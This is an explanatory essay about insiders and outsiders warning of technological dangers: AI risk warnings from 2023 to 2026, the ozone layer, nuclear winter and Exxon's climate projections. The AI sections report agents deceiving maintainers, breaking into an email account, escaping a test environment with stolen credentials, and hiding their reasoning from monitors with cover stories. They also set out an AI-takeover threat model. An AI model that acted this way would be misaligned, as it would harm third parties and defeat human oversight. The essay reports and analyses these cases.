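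Hinton and Bengio spoke before most of their field and before most governments had acted. Bengio wrote in 2023 that the arguments he had once used to dismiss the risk were still common among AI researchers, and the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. But Russell had gone public nine years before Hinton, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky about twenty. AI's insiders therefore warned first only if "insiders" means the computing pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s, and even they came after Butler. The deep-learning pioneers lent their authority to an argument that outsiders had kept making, and they predicted a much earlier date.

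### Yann LeCun's dissent

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023. LeCun, who knew as much about neural networks as they did, thought they were wrong about the risk of extinction.

His main argument dates from a 2019 Scientific American article that he co-wrote, which Fortune quotes. He argued that intelligence by itself does not create a drive for domination "any more than horns do", and that people assume an intelligent machine would want to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors to do so. He also opposed the pause. He said in 2023 that governments could regulate products that reach the public, but that restricting research would only reduce the knowledge needed to make AI safer.

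LeCun's point about evolution is a good answer to anyone who imagines machines with human ambitions, but it does little to address Hinton's argument that an AI could seek control merely as a means to some other goal. LeCun's reply to that argument depends on engineers being able to build AI that pursues its goals only within limits they have set. He believes they can, while Hinton and Bengio think nobody yet knows how, and this disagreement matters more than the one about ambition.

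LeCun also doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI, because text teaches them too little about the physical world. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build systems that learn to predict the physical world. This gives him a commercial interest in language models falling short, much as he once had an interest in Meta being free to develop them. His interest in the new company cannot explain his view of the danger, because he held that view before he founded it.

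Events in 2026 weakened the technical part of LeCun's case. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. LeCun could still be right about the physical world, since mathematics involves no physical objects. But it is now difficult to argue that current methods reason too poorly to be worth worrying about.

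### The Hinton Lectures of November 2026

Hinton's warnings have become blunter since 2023, and he has taken them to officials as well as the public. In September 2026 he addressed a briefing for US senators, as Ma (2026) notes in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. That November, TechRadar's *'It might be that we would have been better off'* reported his suggestion that people might have done better never to develop AI.

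From 9 to 11 November, Hinton hosted the second annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series run by the AI Safety Foundation, which he co-founded. He told the audience that he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. He compared people supervising it to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

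The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who as an early researcher at OpenAI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. The method helped make modern chatbots possible, so Christiano is one of the technology's builders. Unlike Hinton and Bengio, who changed their minds, he has written about the difficulty of controlling AI for more than ten years, and his concern about the technology drew him to work on it.

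Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover: AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is a less extreme claim than extinction. He said a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

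One of his reasons was that training with human ratings, a method he had helped to invent, rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from wanting to help. Christiano described an incident from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation earlier in 2026, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When human maintainers got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done. Field reports that it also broke into a maintainer's email and set up a second agent to pose as a user and argue that the code was reasonable.

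This incident bears on LeCun's argument because the agent needed no drive for domination to deceive people and break into an account. It did both because they helped it finish a task. This is a single case, and it does not show that an AI could overpower a government. But Wiener and Bostrom had predicted this kind of behaviour from theory, and the limits that LeCun expects engineers to build did not prevent it.

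Christiano's other main reason was the speed of progress. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026) covers his second lecture, in which he called the surge in mathematics "an extremely alarming warning shot" and asked what would happen if AI research sped up in the same way. AI systems that improved their successors could make progress much faster. He acknowledged that such a surge might be slower in machine learning, which is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it.

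In a podcast interview a week later, he said he thought the risk of a takeover within the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin reports that he also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. He wanted developers to temporarily stop improving their training algorithms, because their security was too weak to prevent theft. If the leading companies later slowed down for safety, a rival could use the stolen methods to overtake them.

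Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on OpenAI's safety committee, but said that he was speaking as a private citizen. He admitted that few people shared his view on pausing this work. His percentages are personal judgements, not results of a calculation like the one the Los Alamos physicists made for the atmosphere, and other experts can look at the same incidents and choose much lower numbers. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, that will be only weak evidence against his view, because he gave a takeover even odds and hoped that governments would step in first.

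## Staff of AI companies who warned, 2024–2026

Most people who build AI for a company risk more by speaking out than Hinton did, because much of their wealth may be in its shares. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been using former employees' shares to keep them quiet.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused. According to the *New York Times*, he was risking about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

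After Piper's report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and it released former staff from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo had made his choice before these promises. Even after them, OpenAI kept some power over former staff, because shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation.

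On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They warned that people might lose control of AI systems, which could end in human extinction. They offered no new technical evidence and pointed out that governments, other experts and the companies themselves had already acknowledged the risk. They argued that AI companies knew what their systems could do and how well the safeguards worked, but had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could have shared this information, but confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the company that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws mainly cover reports of illegal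 activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

Hilton and colleagues asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, tolerate open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Their boldest request was that companies not punish staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. People felt exposed enough that all four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Of the seven who gave their names, only one listed a current job at an AI company, Google DeepMind.

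The letter followed the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI, where they had led the team on controlling AI smarter than people. Leike wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had responded to such concerns by forming a safety committee that included many of its own board members. The committee was not the independent channel that the letter requested.

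### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

By 2026 employees were speaking more openly, and their warnings could now have the support of senior management. That July more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

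Jacob Coxon went further on 8 September, announcing on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. Coxon, who was 27, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years in all. He helped build the models, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

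Many people outside the companies had already made most of this argument, but Coxon also described things that only colleagues could see. He wrote that executives and senior researchers who chose their words carefully for the press expressed fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). In a later interview, Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said that models recognising when researchers were testing them had become "just a daily fact" of the work. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. His warning was a prediction that a race would force companies to cut corners.

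Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), publicly replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more informative than his percentage, because he would almost certainly know if Anthropic had a plan, while the percentage is a personal estimate that an outsider could reasonably set differently.

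Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, had reached about a million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because Americans had recently turned against data centres and were more willing to hear criticism of AI. He also cites research on how repetition can make a claim seem plausible. True and false claims can both spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience has no bearing on whether he was right.

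### Dismissals and a resignation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

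On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had been posting regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies.

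OpenAI did not say what the three had shared, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, dismissing them over contact with an outside evaluator could lead other staff to tell evaluators less. The three researchers said they feared this had already happened.

David Robinson resigned the same week and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted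 AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

An outsider could have made the comparison with nuclear power, but Robinson supported it with details from inside OpenAI, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. He had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. OpenAI tightened its security after the Hugging Face break-in, but its defences soon failed again. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. The lack of an automatic shutdown is evidence of a specific weakness that a company can fix and an inspector can check.

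OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio's essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* urged others to follow. A company that loses enough skilled people may have to slow down or change, and those who leave can speak without worrying about their jobs. But they stop seeing the newest models, so their knowledge soon goes out of date, and the company loses the employees most likely to object. Hubinger agreed with much of Coxon's warning but stayed.

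### Models that only staff have seen

Some who stayed spoke to reporters anonymously. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

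Safety staff read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts, looking for plans to break rules. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher also argued that models smarter than people could trick them. Norbert Wiener or I. J. Good could have made that argument in the 1960s, but nobody outside the companies could have known the test results.

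Outsiders also cannot check those results. The sources were anonymous, and the report does not specify how many people "many employees" refers to and includes no figures from the tests. Public evidence does confirm one part of the account, that the companies have models stronger than the ones they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The proof does not show that such models are hard to control. The Hugging Face break-in, for which unreleased models were also responsible, is better evidence of that.

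Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The Hugging Face incident supports the first point, since those agents escaped during a test. Internal use prevents customers from misusing a model, but the model can still escape or deceive the staff who use it. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety anyway.

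### Dario Amodei's case for warning while building

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also been warning the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called in September 2026 for slower AI progress. One reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, so progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

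In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei explains why he still builds AI. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that a careful company can push the others to improve. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take much more interest in them. He admits that this approach works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

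Amodei thinks a complete pause is infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. He writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

That last claim matters most, because Amodei's own head of alignment science had said in September that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He and Amodei can both be right only if someone finds a solution before anyone builds such a system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many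 years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

Amodei asked for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and limits on the pace of development. One such limit would be a 60- to 90-day wait before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to copy the model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

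### Do the warnings serve the companies?

A company that calls its product a threat to humanity is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Its warnings may also lead to rules that protect it from competition, because a large company can pay for audits and evaluators more easily than a start-up. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour.

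Anthropic's timing has encouraged this suspicion. On 1 June 2026 it filed confidentially to go public at a valuation close to $1 trillion, according to The Next Web. Days later it called on leading AI companies to slow down or temporarily pause, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark. Amodei's November essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

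But Amodei was already working on AI risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so the share sale cannot explain why he worries about them. Critics have better evidence from February 2026, when Anthropic weakened a promise that could have been expensive to keep. It had promised to stop developing new models if they outpaced its safety measures, as Firstpost reports in *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

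The accusation about regulation fits Amodei's proposals less well. A company that wanted comfortable rules would probably ask for one federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei opposing both. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Large companies could still afford his proposals more easily than small ones.

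Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. It paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Any company might do that after an embarrassing failure, so the six-week delay is more telling if, as Amodei says, nothing had gone wrong. He calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

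Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day waiting period, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic could still lose customers and some of its lead in six weeks, so the delay can be a real sacrifice for the company without making anyone much safer.

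Outsiders cannot easily confirm that Anthropic's pause in pretraining was even a sacrifice. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead.

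Coxon's warning is much harder to dismiss as advertising. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. Fortune (2026) argued that this protects him from the charge that he stood to make millions. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so the defense is incomplete, but publicly accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

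### What the law protects

The LessWrong reply assumes that an employee who saw a false safety claim could safely report it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the largest AI models, as measured by computation. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act treats a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

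The danger does not have to be illegal, which addresses one of the main complaints in the 2024 letter. Companies may not punish a protected employee for reporting it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, and may not use a contract to prevent such a report. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever reported a concern.

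These limits exclude much of what AI company staff have done since 2024. Coxon trained models and did not assess their risks, so SB 53 probably would not have covered him. Robinson's job probably did qualify, but the act does not protect writing for a magazine. It also does not list independent evaluators such as METR among the people an employee may tell. Other employment laws may help in particular cases, but SB 53 does not give staff the right to warn the public, which the 2024 letter requested.

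In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors, whatever their role, if they reported serious AI dangers to regulators, to Congress or within their company. It would not protect them for going to the press. At the end of November 2026 states were still leading AI regulation, according to Lotz, and politicians in Washington were arguing over whether federal law should override state rules. A broad federal override could remove California's protections without replacing them.

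## Cases in which outsiders spoke first

Whistleblower protection helps only when someone inside an organisation has noticed a danger. The companies that made ozone-destroying gases apparently had not, and the people who prepared for nuclear war had overlooked how smoke from burning cities might affect the climate. Exxon's scientists, however, predicted global warming accurately, while the company's leaders told the public that the science was too uncertain to support such predictions.

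### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that the American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity by the mid-1970s. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of CFCs in the atmosphere and found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there.

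Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the atmosphere and published their findings in *Nature* in June 1974. CFCs stay intact until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so it can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground.

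Molina and Rowland were outside the CFC industry, but they were chemists, so their field was close to it. Their question was about atmospheric chemistry, which nobody needed to know to make a good refrigerant. The chemical stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also allowed them to reach the ozone layer. Maxwell and Briscoe mention no earlier warning from inside the industry in their history.

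DuPont and other manufacturers spent several million dollars on academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", but also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. Its customers moved faster, beginning with Johnson Wax, which announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in aerosols. Other large companies followed, and federal agencies then proposed phasing out nonessential aerosol uses.

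The weak point of DuPont's promise was that DuPont would decide which research was credible. In 1979 it said that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected", according to a campaign group's paper, *Du Pont*. But the theory predicted slow depletion, as DuPont acknowledged in a later position statement, so detecting none after five years was poor evidence against it.

For a while, the scientific evidence shifted in DuPont's favour. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, but lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4% in 1982 and 1983. DuPont, which had helped to found an industry alliance to resist further rules, stopped funding its research on substitutes.

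In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The loss was far bigger and faster than anyone had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, an atmospheric scientist hired in the early 1980s, began their own review. They found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers accepted this, and that September DuPont came out in favour of international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in production by 2000.

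Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its mind. CFCs had become barely profitable, and the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would not pay that while the old chemicals were available. DuPont's executives maintained that they had simply followed the science. By 1986 both motives favored the same decision, so it is impossible to tell from the decision alone which mattered more. DuPont did not announce that it would stop making CFCs altogether until March 1988, after new measurements had shown ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Shortly before the announcement, three senators had written to remind the company of its 1974 promise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

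### Nuclear winter

Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric scientist, raised the question of what burning cities would do to the climate, which the weapons establishments had not done in the almost four decades since Hiroshima. A Swedish journal had asked him to write about nuclear war and the ozone layer, and he had recently been sampling smoke from forest fires in Brazil. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), he noticed that a National Academy of Sciences panel's 1975 review of nuclear war had concentrated on dust and had not fully considered smoke. In 1982 he and John Birks estimated that fires from a nuclear war could darken the sky at midday.

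*Nuclear winter* (Turco 1983) estimated how cold it would get, which Crutzen and Birks had not done. Turco wrote it with four colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they had previously studied how dust from volcanoes, asteroid impacts and Martian storms affects temperature. Soot absorbs sunlight, which leaves the ground below dark and cold. It also heats the air around it, which can lift the soot above the rain clouds that would otherwise wash it out. The paper predicted months of freezing temperatures, and severe effects even from a war with only 100 megatons of explosive power. Turco worked for a defence contractor, R&D Associates, so this second warning did not come entirely from outside the military world.

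Earlier researchers had mainly considered the dust that a nuclear war would put into the atmosphere. In 1956 US Weather Bureau scientists thought a nuclear war could conceivably throw up enough dust to start an ice age. The 1975 panel compared the effects to those of a large volcanic eruption and concluded that they would probably fall within the climate's normal variation. A volcano is a reasonable model for the dust from an explosion but a poor one for a burning city, because soot absorbs much more sunlight than dust does. Some studies in the mid-1960s mentioned smoke in passing, according to the magazine Physics Today, but nobody calculated its effect until Crutzen and Birks did.

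The sociologist Lynn Eden offers a further explanation in *Whole World on Fire*. She argues that American war planners counted blast damage and ignored fire damage because of how their organisations framed the problem. A reviewer in Physics Today objected that specialists had known about fire damage for years and that Eden was alleging a conspiracy. The reviewer may be right about the specialists, but someone can know that a city will burn without asking where the smoke will go. There was also little pressure to look for new effects. Blast, fire and fallout had "always seemed horrible enough", in the words of Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*.

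Edward Teller, who had asked in 1942 whether a bomb could ignite the air, had never thought of the danger from smoke, according to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a reprint of an article by the National Security Archive. Scientists at Livermore, the weapons laboratory Teller had founded, studied the problem after Crutzen and Birks raised it. In *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* (August 1983), Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues considered a war with about 6,300 warheads and found that smoke could block at least 90% of the sunlight reaching the northern hemisphere and cool the middle of continents by up to 30°C. Livermore evidently had people who could do the calculation, but nobody had thought to ask them for it earlier.

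### How cold would it get?

The first estimates had obvious weaknesses. Turco's model represented height but not geography, so it had no oceans to keep the land warm, and it spread the smoke evenly over the whole hemisphere from the start. Weinberger (1985), then US defence secretary, pointed this out to Congress in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*. He also cited a study of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, which found that wildfires would produce between 30 and 300 times less smoke than Turco had assumed. This error was serious, but it did not affect Turco's estimate of smoke from cities. In 1986 two climate scientists predicted a milder "nuclear fall".

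Since 2007, researchers with much better climate models have again predicted severe cooling. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reports that most have found global effects even from a war between India and Pakistan, though scientists at Los Alamos found negligible ones. Researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether it would get there. That depends on how much of a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) lists large uncertainties at each of these steps.

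*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a division between university scientists, who expect severe cooling, and weapons-laboratory scientists, who doubt it and whose employers benefit from a large arsenal. The division is not that neat, since the Livermore weapons laboratory's own 1983 study broadly supported the warning. Turco's group also had a political aim, because it announced its results to promote arms control. The outsiders were right that the effect needed studying, although nobody can yet say how cold a nuclear winter would be. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

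### What Exxon's scientists predicted

In July 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, showed the company's top managers a graph projecting that carbon dioxide would make the earth hotter than it had been for at least 150,000 years. Exxon then built up its own climate research programme. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how accurate the company's forecasts were.

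A search of 32 internal Exxon documents and 72 scientific publications by company scientists found 16 projections of future temperature, in seven internal memos and five published papers dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon scientists produced 12 of these with models they built or ran, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures recorded up to 2019, or up to its final year if that came earlier. Ten of the 16 matched the observed rate of warming within the margin of error. A good climate model can fail this test if the forecaster guessed future carbon dioxide emissions wrongly. The researchers therefore also tested how much warming each model produced for a given increase in trapped heat, and 12 of the 16 passed. The study's headline range of 63% to 83% comes from the first test. The lower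 figure is ten of 16 projections, and the higher is ten of 12, which counts each graph or table only once.

The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, and 18 projections by university and government scientists averaged 0.19°C. Supran and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% means perfect agreement with the temperature record and zero means doing no better than assuming no change. The company's projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%. In 11 documents from 1979 to 1985, company scientists estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable, and their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, announced that it had detected a human effect.

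Seven of the projections came from a single model in 1985, so these were not 16 separate successes. Two of the study's three authors have also given expert help in climate change lawsuits, including some against ExxonMobil (Exxon's name since a 1999 merger). But the documents are public, so anyone can check the figures.

### What the company told the public

A 1988 internal memo recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science of the greenhouse effect. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference in global temperature would be 1.3°C.

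Some uncertainty was real, since the company's projections differed from one another and Tillerson could have had effects other than global temperature in mind. But Supran and colleagues found no company scientist who suggested that human-caused warming would not happen or that it would be indistinguishable from natural changes. ExxonMobil and its defenders deny that the company foresaw the threat in the way its critics claim.

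Independent scientists had been publishing projections of global warming similar to Exxon's since 1970, and the NASA scientist James Hansen presented his to Congress in 1988. Some of Exxon's scientists published theirs too, so the company did not keep global warming secret. But its leaders did not tell the public that its own research agreed with the outsiders' work. That agreement would have been valuable evidence, because an oil company had good reason to hope for a different answer.

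### Not seeing a danger and not reporting it

DuPont and the weapons laboratories failed to see a danger until scientists from other fields described it, much as synthetic biologists planned mirror bacteria in 2019 with no immunologist present. In DuPont's case, it helped that outsiders could study the problem without the company's permission. Lovelock needed only air samples, and Molina and Rowland needed only published chemistry and laboratory measurements. Legal protection for whistleblowers could not have helped in 1973 because, as far as anyone knows, nobody at DuPont had anything to report.

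When the facts are secret, an organisation has to bring in people from other fields itself, and it may not know which fields it needs. The National Academy's 1975 panel was supposed to consider the worldwide effects of nuclear war, but it paid too little attention to smoke. The panel's published reasoning proved more useful than its conclusion, because Crutzen could see what was missing from it.

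Exxon's scientists were already right, and several had published their projections, but executives contradicted the findings anyway. Hiring more scientists or giving them a right to speak would therefore not have been enough. A more direct remedy would be to require companies to disclose what their own research shows about the dangers of their products, and to penalise them for telling the public otherwise. Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued ExxonMobil and other oil companies to hold them responsible after the fact.

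A company that fails to spot a danger can end up resisting the warning when outsiders give it, as DuPont did. Before 1974, DuPont did not know that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, so it had no warning to pass on. After reading Molina and Rowland's argument that they could, it spent most of the next twelve years telling officials that the evidence was too weak to act on.

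## Which insiders warn: distance from the work

A chemist who tests a product, a manager who reads the results and a customer who buys it know different things about it and have different reasons to trust it. The public may have overlooked such differences at DuPont and seen everyone there as equally close to CFCs. If doubt depends on how close people are to the work, that distance might help predict who will warn.

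In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) proposes that doubt about a technology is fairly high among its makers, lowest among people who are committed to it but only use it, and high again among people who are estranged from it or prefer a rival. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of doubt against distance from the work. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to say that confidence just falls with distance, so that the makers trust a technology most and people who know nothing about it fear it most.

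### Engineers who doubted their missiles

MacKenzie developed the idea while studying nuclear missile guidance systems for his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*. Accuracy mattered because a missile can destroy an enemy missile in its underground silo only by landing very close to it. But nobody could observe how accurate the missiles would be in a nuclear war, so engineers had to estimate it from test flights, component tests and calculations. The engineers knew how many uncertain assumptions went into the estimate, while officers and officials mostly saw only the result.

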